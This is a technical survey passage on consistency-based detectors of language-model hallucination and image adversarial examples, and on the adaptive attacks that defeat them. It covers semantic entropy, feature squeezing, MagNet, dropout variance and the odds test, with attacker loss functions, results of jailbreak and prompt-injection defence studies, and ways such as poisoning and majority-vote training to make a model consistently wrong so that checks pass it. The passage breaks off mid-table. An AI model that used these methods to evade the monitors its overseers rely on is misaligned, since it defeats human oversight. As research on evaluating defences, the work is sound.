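# Consistency-based detectors of AI hallucination and misbehaviour under adaptive optimization

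## How consistency detectors work and what it means to optimize against them

A consistency detector is a program that judges an AI model's output by running the model more than once and measuring how far the runs agree. Its best-known use is catching hallucinations, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent, grammatical text that is factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, still produce such text, and readers usually can't recognize it by its tone. Researchers have also used the principle to detect images altered to fool a classifier and assistants hijacked by hidden instructions. Most designs treat disagreement as the warning sign, but a few look for agreement instead. For example, if an assistant takes the same action whether or not it can see the user's request,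 something other than the user probably caused the action.

Consistency detectors are practical because they need no database of facts or labelled examples of errors, and the simplest ones need no access to the inside of the model. They rely on a statistical pattern in which wrong outputs tend to vary more than right ones. Someone may have a reason to break that pattern, and training may break it without anyone intending to. Evidence that these detectors work on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't show that they keep working under optimization, which here means any search over inputs or model weights that pushes the detector's score in one direction.

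### Why wrong answers tend to vary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

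If a fact appears many times in the training data, the model puts most of its probability on wordings of that fact, so ten sampled answers will say the same thing in different words. If the training data contain little on the subject, the probability is spread over different answers that only sound right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France, which one model might answer with Paris three times and a less informed model with Naples, Rome and Berlin. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, in which a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

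The argument is that a model's answers vary when it lacks information, not whenever it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have changed them. They exclude models that are consistently wrong because their training data contained a common misconception, models that mislead in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because all of these can produce the same wrong answer every time.

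Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) conclude in *SAC3* that a model's agreement with itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. When they asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number, it wrongly said no. It said no again when they repeated the question, offering 7 and 13 as divisors on one run and 7 and 19 on another. They also found that the model's low-temperature answer could be right while the higher-temperature samples were wrong, so a detector comparing them would raise a false alarm.

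### From several answers to one score

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed an early consistency detector that benchmarks still include. The method draws 20 further answers to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original answer against them. In one variant, a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies or contradicts another estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. In another, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75. Scoring sentences separately means the method can flag one that contains a doubtful date in an otherwise sound paragraph.

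Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, scores the question instead. It first draws ten answers at temperature 1. (An eleventh, drawn at temperature 0.1, stands for the model's best answer, and the researchers use it to check accuracy.)

The procedure then groups the ten answers by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. One-way entailment would be too loose, since "in Paris" implies "in France" but is a different answer. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. A second language model (GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments) judges entailment.

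What remains is to measure how spread out the groups are, and for this the method uses Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i. If the model's token probabilities are available, one can estimate pᵢ by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group and rescaling so that the groups sum to 1. Otherwise, one can use the fraction of sampled answers that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call this second version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well.

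Take a user who asks in which year a certain bridge opened. Of ten sampled answers, six say 1932, three say 1934 and one says 1930. The counting version gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten answers that all disagreed would give ln 10, or about 2.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the question. It does so even if 1932 is correct, because nothing in the calculation refers to the truth. Now let all ten answers say 1934, and let 1934 be wrong. There is one group with probability 1, its entropy is 0, and the answer passes with the best score the detector can give.

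An attack doesn't need to make the model's answers unanimous. At this threshold, nine matching wrong answers out of ten are enough, since a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 and passes, while a seven-to-three split gives 0.61 and fails.

The grouping step can also introduce errors. In one published example, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The entailment judge put them in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Longer texts require more steps. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each one into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and generate three new answers to every question. They then averaged the entropies.

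### Variants and their cost

Sampling several answers takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as producing one normal answer, according to *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which cuts generation time by up to a factor of three by reusing computation where sampled answers begin with the same words. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number of samples instead. It replaces the simple count with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about the spread of meanings and updates it with each answer, and it draws more answers only where the estimate is still uncertain. This method matched the detection quality of the simple count with 59% of the samples.

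Other variants differ in what they change between runs. The SAC3 method of Zhang and colleagues rephrases the question and can also ask a second model. In one example, a model said that 3691 is not prime. When asked whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself, the same model said yes, and the contradiction exposed the error.

Once trained, a semantic entropy probe needs only one run of the model instead of several. Kossen and colleagues first compute semantic entropy for a set of training questions, using ten samples each, and label every question high or low. They then record the model's hidden states (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text) at one layer and one token position, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector. The labels come from the model's own samples, so training needs no correct answers. The probes predicted high or low entropy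 with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

To test the probe, the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's output also fell, although its training had included no such passages. However, the probes were worse than full sampling at detecting wrong answers. A probe is strictly a single-pass detector, but it belongs here because it is trained to predict disagreement among sampled answers. It is also easier for an attacker with access to the model to optimize against, because its output is a smooth function rather than a count of groups of answers.

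### Accuracy when nobody works against the detector

The 2024 experiments covered six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all since superseded, on five sets of questions ranging from trivia to school arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning. Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its main answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness scored 0.687. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of the datasets because the models made too few mistakes with them. The models therefore often lacked the knowledge to answer, which is the condition the researchers designed the method for.

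Newer figures are lower. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under one protocol on 17 datasets, with five samples per question and GPT-4o-mini labelling the answers as correct or hallucinated. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, it includes perplexity, a single-pass score that measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model.

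| Task and detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Questions: semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Questions: semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Questions: perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Maths: SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.810 | 0.766 | 0.682 | 0.611 |
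| Maths: semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.516 | 0.583 | 0.616 |
| Maths: semantic entropy probe | 0.825 | 0.635 | 0.577 | 0.583 |
| Maths: perplexity | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.630 | 0.776 |

Semantic entropy's scores of 0.79 and around 0.6 aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark used half as many samples, other models, a wider mix of questions and a different judge. Still, the benchmark scored every detector on the same answers, and perplexity, which takes almost no extra compute, beat semantic entropy in all eight comparisons. On mathematics with the two Llama models, semantic entropy was close to chance.

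On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained to imitate semantic entropy scored far above semantic entropy itself, the reverse of what Kossen and colleagues had found. This may be because entropy estimated from only five samples is noisy and fitting a probe over many questions averages out some of the noise, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. Even before anyone optimizes against them, these detectors provide real information about errors but miss many of them, and how many they miss depends heavily on the model and the task.

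### Four kinds of pressure

A consistency detector's score depends on the input, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the randomness of sampling. Optimization can change the score through the input or the weights, whether or not anyone intends it to.

An attacker who writes the input leaves the model unchanged and looks for a prompt, image or document that produces a bad output but still gets a good score from the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes two such threats for language models. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its designers prohibited. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in something the model will read, such as an email or web page, to make the model act against its user.

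An attacker who alters the weights has more freedom. They might fine-tune a model before passing it on, or slip chosen examples into its training data. The model could then give the same false answer to an ordinary question on every run, so inspecting the input would reveal nothing.

Training can optimize against a consistency detector without an attacker. Some developers train models on questions without known answers by sampling several answers to each question and rewarding those that match the most common one. This majority-vote reward directly encourages the agreement that a consistency detector measures, and it is the same whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

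Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, may also unintentionally make answers more uniform. This pressure is the weakest of the four and the hardest to avoid, because nearly every model in use has been through post-training. Evidence about this effect helps show how detectors perform by default, while evidence from attacks helps show how they perform in the worst case, and a detector could do well in one case and badly in the other.

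### The attacker's tools

Most of the relevant techniques come from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has used optimization to alter slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed changes to each image x, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The attacker then searches that set for the change that maximizes the classifier's loss L, a measure of how badly it does on the correct label y.

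Projected gradient descent is the standard way to look for that point. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, the projection Π moves any pixel outside the allowed range back into it, and the process repeats. (The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss.) To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other method relying on gradients alone would find much stronger examples.

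An attacker who also has to get past a detector needs a new loss, one that is low only when the input both fools the classifier and evades the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes building such a loss and calls its design the hardest part of the attack. Against a consistency detector, the loss might be low only when the classifier gives the same wrong label to every version of the image that the detector compares.

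Randomness gets in the way here. If a detector adds fresh noise or draws fresh samples on each run, the gradient from one run points towards fooling that run and perhaps no other. Expectation over transformation, a method by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, deals with this by averaging. At each step the attacker draws a batch of random transformations t from the distribution T that the classifier's input will pass through, computes the gradient through each one, and follows the mean. The quantity to maximize is the expected log-probability of the attacker's chosen label, less a penalty for visible change:

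E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ distance(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

Athalye and colleagues applied this to 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, and tested every result under 1,000 new random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the transformed versions, and its accuracy on the true label fell from 70.0% to 0.9%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints.

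The classifier in these experiments had no detector attached, but the result is directly relevant to consistency detectors. A detector that rotated the image, added noise and compared the labels would have got "rifle" quite consistently for the turtle. Randomness still helps the defender somewhat, because the attack generally needed a larger change when the range of transformations was wider.

Text is harder to optimize than images because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and prefer methods that work on the text itself. In a search attack, a language model proposes variations on a prompt, and the attacker keeps those that score best. A reinforcement-learning attack also trains the proposing model on the scores. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked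 by hand.

Search and reinforcement learning can optimize against a detector using only its score, without a gradient. An attacker who knows how the detector works and can query the model can compute that score by sampling ten answers to a candidate prompt, grouping them and calculating the entropy. Each attempt then requires ten answers instead of one, which slows an attack but doesn't rule it out.

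### What surviving would mean

How much a successful defence proves depends on the kind of attack it withstood. A static attack doesn't take the detector into account, and is typically a fixed list of prompts that worked on another model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is designed after the defence is fully specified, exploits knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker can know and do. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack again.

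The same work recommends running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. Suppose one attack breaks the defence on the first half of a test set and another breaks it on the second half. Testing with either attack alone would suggest that the defence holds half the time, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

Researchers have more than once tested defences only against fixed attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) found this was true of the great majority of the image detectors it reviewed, even though their designers claimed robustness against all attacks. For language models, Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success close to zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against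 most of the defences. Two of the defences, which mark off trusted text or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but their search-based attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

How strong an attack can be also depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries, and gets back either token probabilities or only the finished text. White-box access can only help, so a detector that withstands the best white-box attack also withstands black-box ones. But it is hard to know whether the attack tested was the best, because when an attack fails, a stronger one might have succeeded.

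The score must also account for false alarms, because any detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such experiments, recommends attacking the complete defence end to end and, where a defence can reject inputs, reporting the full curve of detections against false alarms. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reduces the curve to a single figure. The defender sets the threshold to wrongly flag a fixed share of innocent inputs, and the measure is the share of attacks that reach their goal unflagged. The paper reports results at 5%, the rate many earlier papers had used, and at 50%, an extreme that no practical system could accept.

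A consistency detector would survive adaptive optimization if, after an adaptive attacker had done their best, it still flagged most bad outputs at a tolerable false positive rate, fixed in advance on ordinary inputs. AUROC can make a detector look better than it is by this standard, because it averages over all thresholds, including useless ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 would mean catching about 31% of the wrong answers at a 5% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.60 would mean catching about 10%. These figures are rough because real entropy scores aren't bell-shaped, but they suggest that an attacker may not need to reduce detection by much to defeat the detector.

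Training a model's weights against a detector can also make the model's answers more uniform. This lowers the entropy of right and wrong answers alike, so a threshold of 0.5 set before training may flag almost nothing. A defender can lower the threshold until the false positive rate returns to 5%, which recovers the lost detections as long as wrong answers still vary more than right ones. Once most wrong answers have an entropy of exactly zero, no threshold will separate them from the right answers that also score zero.

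## Attack experiments on image detectors that compare several versions of an input

Around 2017, researchers proposed a first generation of consistency detectors for image classifiers. Some ran the classifier on an altered copy of each image, such as a blurred one, and flagged the image if the prediction changed. Others ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off. The designers expected a photograph of a ship to keep its label under these changes, but an adversarial example to lose its effect because it depends on a precise pattern of small pixel changes.

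Most of the experiments used two collections of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. The usual measure of how much an attack changes an image is L2 distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1). Most of the attacks had no fixed limit on distortion and searched for the smallest change that worked. A detector could therefore help either by making the attack fail or by forcing changes large enough for a person to notice.

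### The attacker's loss

Nearly all the attacks below build on one by the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first part is the squared distortion, which keeps the change small. In the second part, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the Z values are logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each label before converting them to probabilities. The difference is positive until t has the highest logit, then becomes negative. The confidence, κ, sets how large a lead the attacker wants t to have. The attack chooses the weight c by binary search.

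To evade a detector with score D and threshold τ as well, the attacker can add a third part:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′) + d · max( D(x′) − τ , 0 )

The new term is zero for every image the detector accepts and grows as the score D rises above the threshold. Gradient descent can use this term only if a small change to the image produces a small, smooth change in D. Several of these detectors had scores without that property, so their attackers had to find a substitute.

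### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) presents a detector that removes detail a classifier shouldn't need and checks whether the prediction changes. One squeezer rounds each pixel value to a few levels. With only two levels, an MNIST digit becomes pure black and white, and brightening a nearly black pixel by 0.3 has no effect because the pixel rounds back to black. Another squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks. A third, for colour images, averages similar patches from a wider area.

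The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities before and after squeezing. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete confidence in two different labels. The detector takes the highest score across its squeezers, and Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning would exceed it. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so the detector would flag a digit whose leading label fell from 99.9% to 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, where squeezing also disturbs predictions for ordinary images, it was 1.14. An image labelled "truck" with 90% probability before squeezing and 40% after would score about 1.0 and pass, even if the squeezed copy had a different label.

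Against eleven static attacks, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The false positive rates were 4%, 5% and 8%. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 21% of the examples from one of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, a crude attack that takes a single gradient step. Xu and colleagues suspected that the squeezers were suited to small changes and worked poorly on the larger ones this attack makes.

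An earlier note on the method, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported 98.80% detection accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against static versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked a detector from that period with full knowledge of how it worked. They ran the classifier on both the image and its smoothed copy, and used both gradients to push the image towards a wrong label. Rounding gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. They therefore left the rounded copy out of the gradient and checked during the search whether the current image fooled the classifier while scoring below the detector's threshold. They also restarted the search from several random points.

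They took 100 test images from each dataset, dropped those the classifier already misclassified, and attacked all the rest successfully. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so they were on average more consistent than the originals by the detector's measure.

The attack's distortion was 0.601 against the combined CIFAR-10 detector and 0.945 against colour reduction alone. An image that gets past the combined detector will normally also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so 0.945 can't be the least distortion an attacker needs. The distortions reported in this literature are upper bounds on that minimum, and a better search could lower any of them.

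### The reply, and a simpler attack

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on their newer MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong label counted, and to 24% when the attacker had to reach the label the classifier ranked least likely. Each image took about 20 seconds, about 60 times as long as with the original attack. They then made the rounding cutoff random instead of fixing it at 0.5, which reduced the success rate for any wrong label from 68% to 17%. When they adapted the attack to optimize against three cutoffs at once, the rate rose to 46.5%, though many of the images were no longer recognizable.

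They also argued that the attack changed images too much for its successes to count. When they capped the change in each pixel at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But they imposed the cap by clipping images that the attack had already produced. An attacker who knew the cap would search within it from the start, and this test doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

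Sharma and Chen (2018) soon superseded the 68% figure in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They used the same classifiers and thresholds, with no detector term in the loss, and only raised κ, the lead required of the wrong label. With a large enough lead, the wrong label still wins after squeezing, and the classifier gives it a probability close to 100% both before and after, so the two predictions barely differ. Xu and colleagues had tested the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 10, where it beat the MNIST detector on 0% of 100 images. At κ = 40 it succeeded on 87%, and a variant that also penalizes the sum of absolute pixel changes succeeded on 97%. On CIFAR-10, the original attack's success rate rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70.

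An attack that ignored the detector thus did better on MNIST than one built around it, probably because the adaptive attack was set to require too small a lead for the wrong class. But neither study establishes what happens on MNIST under a strict limit per pixel. The largest change to any pixel in Sharma and Chen's high-confidence digits averaged more than 0.8. An attack that spread its changes evenly needed a limit of 0.9 to succeed every time, and it visibly damaged the digits. On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded on every image without changing any pixel by more than 0.07.

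### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) learns how to alter the input, whereas rounding and smoothing are fixed operations that an attacker can look up. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input from a simpler internal representation. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images, it should reproduce those well and distort anything unusual. One detector measures how much the autoencoder's copy differs from the image. Another, the consistency detector proper, compares the classifier's predictions on the image and on the copy. It divides the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities, to keep very confident predictions from looking identical. Images that pass go through an autoencoder again, and the classifier labels the result.

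Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, MagNet correctly classified more than 99% of MNIST adversarial examples for nine of the ten attacks tested. Accuracy on adversarial examples fell to zero when the attacker knew every detail of the classifier and the defence. Meng then trained many autoencoders and picked one at random for each use. With this change, accuracy was 80% against an attacker who knew the design but not the trained weights.

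Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested that less informed attacker. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and used the three-part loss above, with the second and third parts summed over all 32. An image had to fool the classifier after passing through each of these autoencoders, and all of their detectors had to accept it. They set these detectors to flag 1% of normal images, ten times the rate of the real ones, to allow for differences between their copies and the target. The resulting images succeeded against autoencoders the attackers had never seen in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

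Only the CIFAR-10 version included the detector that compares predictions, so only its result bears on consistency. The attack on that version needed a distortion of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for an undefended classifier. Keeping the weights secret made little difference because the autoencoders had all learned much the same thing, and an image that fooled 32 of them usually fooled another.

### Blurring and random sub-networks

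*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* covers ten detectors from seven papers. Two of the detectors are the kind this section covers. The others look for statistical oddities in the image or in the network's internal values, or train a second network to recognize attacks. Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who didn't know about it. They then tested the detectors that withstood this attacker against one who knew everything about the detector, and none of them withstood it.

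One of the two methods averages each 3-by-3 block of pixels before classifying the image. Against the unaware attacker, this blur undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples on MNIST, and making examples that survived it took three times the distortion. But averaging over a small window is the same operation as a convolutional layer, a standard part of these networks, so the informed attacker treated the blur as an extra first layer and ran the usual attack through it. The distortion needed didn't rise. This attack had to fool the classifier only on the blurred image. The attack on feature squeezing by He and colleagues covers the harder case, in which the smoothed and unsmoothed versions must agree.

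The other detector, by Feinman and colleagues, uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Dropout is normally a training technique, but here it stays on while the network classifies, so every run uses a different thinned network. The detector runs the image through the network L times (Carlini and Wagner used 30) and computes

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

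where Fᵣ(x) is the list of label probabilities from one run. This is the variance of each label's probability across the runs, summed over the labels. If every run gives the same prediction, U is 0. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of examples from two weak attacks on MNIST, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It also caught 75% of static Carlini and Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

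Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed. They treated "flagged" as an eleventh label, with a logit that rose with U, and designed the attack to avoid that label. This method had worked on other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the examples. U depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude where logits usually vary by one, so no single weight c suited the whole search. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attack.

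Their second attempt left U out of the loss. They drew a set of thinned networks, held them fixed, and summed the ordinary misclassification loss over all of them, much as expectation over transformation averages over random changes to an image. If enough thinned networks agree on the wrong label, a newly drawn one very probably will too, so the variance is low even though the attack doesn't minimize it directly. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

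### What the extra distortion was worth

The attacks succeeded so often that the detectors' main benefit was the extra distortion they forced attackers to add. The table also shows how much each pixel value would change if the attacker spread the distortion evenly, as a share of the full range from 0 to 1.

| Detector and attack | Images | Attack success | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector | If spread evenly |
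|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, adaptive attack | MNIST | 100% | 1.38 | 4.76 | 17% |
| Feature squeezing, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 1.1% |
| Feature squeezing, raised confidence | MNIST | 97% | not given | 3.80 | 14% |
| Feature squeezing, raised confidence | CIFAR-10 | 96% | not given | 1.42 | 2.6% |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 8% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
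| Dropout | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 3.68 | 13% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 98% | about 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0% |

The rows don't rank the detectors, because the classifiers differed and the attacks on feature squeezing could produce any wrong label, while those on MagNet and dropout had to produce a particular one. But the gap between the two datasets is much larger than these differences. On MNIST, evading dropout took 1.8 times the usual distortion, and the changes were close to noticeable. On CIFAR-10 it took five times the usual distortion, by far the largest increase in the ten-detector study, but the changes were still invisible because the usual distortion was so small. The increase therefore gave no practical protection to a system that relied on a person noticing altered images.

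Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken, and called randomness the most promising direction for further work. An attacker who can't predict which units dropout will remove must find an image that fools nearly all of the possible resulting networks. This is about as hard as fooling a separate network that the attacker can't see, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the distortion of an ordinary attack. Dropout therefore removed most of the advantage of white-box access, but it didn't stop the attacker, because some adversarial examples also work on unseen networks. On MNIST, images made against one network fooled another trained on different data 90% of the time, and 98% with 15% more distortion.

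Making separately trained networks agree on a wrong label was no harder. Warren He and colleagues also attacked a detector that combines one general digit classifier with up to 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The detector assigns its highest confidence when every network that can output a label votes for it. The attack chose a wrong label and minimized the summed loss of all the networks that could vote for it. For every MNIST image they tried, the attack made all of those networks vote for the wrong label, with an average distortion of 2.50.

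### A detector that reported partial resistance

The main exception to these near-total defeats comes from a detector's own designers. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that alters an image and flags it if the label changes. The strength of the alteration depends on how varied the image's pixel values are. The detector rounds the pixel values of simple images to two levels, moderately complex ones to four and complex ones to six, and it smooths only the complex ones. In tests on 21,673 static adversarial examples and as many normal images, it caught 95.00% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.13% of the normal images.

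Liang and colleagues then modified the Carlini and Wagner attack so that it accepted an image only if the classifier gave the same wrong label before and after noise reduction. The attack succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 MNIST digits, so even taken at face value, the result means that the detector missed about two-thirds of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner had reported success rates of 98% to 100% against other detectors, and Liang and colleagues concluded from the comparison that their method makes attacks harder.

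The test also couldn't rule out that a better attack would have succeeded on the remaining third. As described, the attack accepted an image only if the two labels agreed. This condition rejects bad candidates but, unlike a term in the loss, doesn't steer the search towards good ones. For a simple image such as a handwritten digit, the detector only rounds pixel values to two levels. This is essentially the one-bit squeezer that He and colleagues beat on every digit with repeated random starts. They used a different classifier, so their 100% success rate doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that some of the failures were due to the search rather than the detector.

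Higher-confidence attacks might also evade the detector, but Liang and colleagues tested none above κ = 4. In their static tests on MNIST, the share of attacks caught fell from 98.89% at κ = 0 to 96.38% at κ = 4. Sharma and Chen found that feature squeezing failed on MNIST only at κ between 20 and 40. Liang and colleagues also did not run the detector-aware attack on colour photographs, for which their method adds smoothing, or report how much distortion the successful attacks needed.

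## Attack experiments on image detectors that measure stability under noise

In 2019, two research groups published detectors that add random noise to an image and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Both groups ran adaptive attacks on their own detectors, which few designers had done two years earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether designers' own adaptive attacks had been strong enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including both noise detectors. Nearly all of the thirteen had come with an adaptive attack. The new attacks reduced the performance of every defence to well below what its designers had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues published results for every defence they initially selected, and the designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

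Most of the attacks below change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range (about 3%), which people rarely notice. In 2017, most attackers searched for the smallest distortion that worked instead of setting a fixed limit.

### The odds test

Roth and colleagues called their 2019 detector "The Odds are Odd". It relies on the observation that noise tends to push an adversarial example's logits back towards the true label. For the predicted label y and any other label i, the detector takes the gap between their logits:

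Δᵢ(x) = z(x)ᵢ − z(x)ᵧ

The gap is negative, because y has the highest logit. The detector then adds many random noise patterns δ to the image and averages the change in the gap:

Δ̄ᵢ(x) = E[ Δᵢ(x + δ) − Δᵢ(x) ]

A large value means that noise has raised the score of label i relative to that of y. If the value exceeds a threshold for any label, the detector flags the image. On CIFAR-10, the designers reported catching 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, mostly in tests where the attacker didn't know about the detector. They also tried combining projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation to make the wrong label persist under noise, but this attack rarely succeeded.

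Tramèr and colleagues explained why by splitting the statistic in two:

Δ̄ᵢ(x) = E[ z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)ᵧ ] + ( z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ ) = s₁ + s₂

The confidence term, s₂, is the predicted label's lead on the image without noise. The noise term, s₁, is the average gap with noise added, and it becomes positive if noise often makes label i overtake y. An attacker needs their sum to be small. The invented numbers below show how different images would score against a threshold of 3.

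| Image | Confidence term s₂ | Noise term s₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | −7 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the smallest change | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
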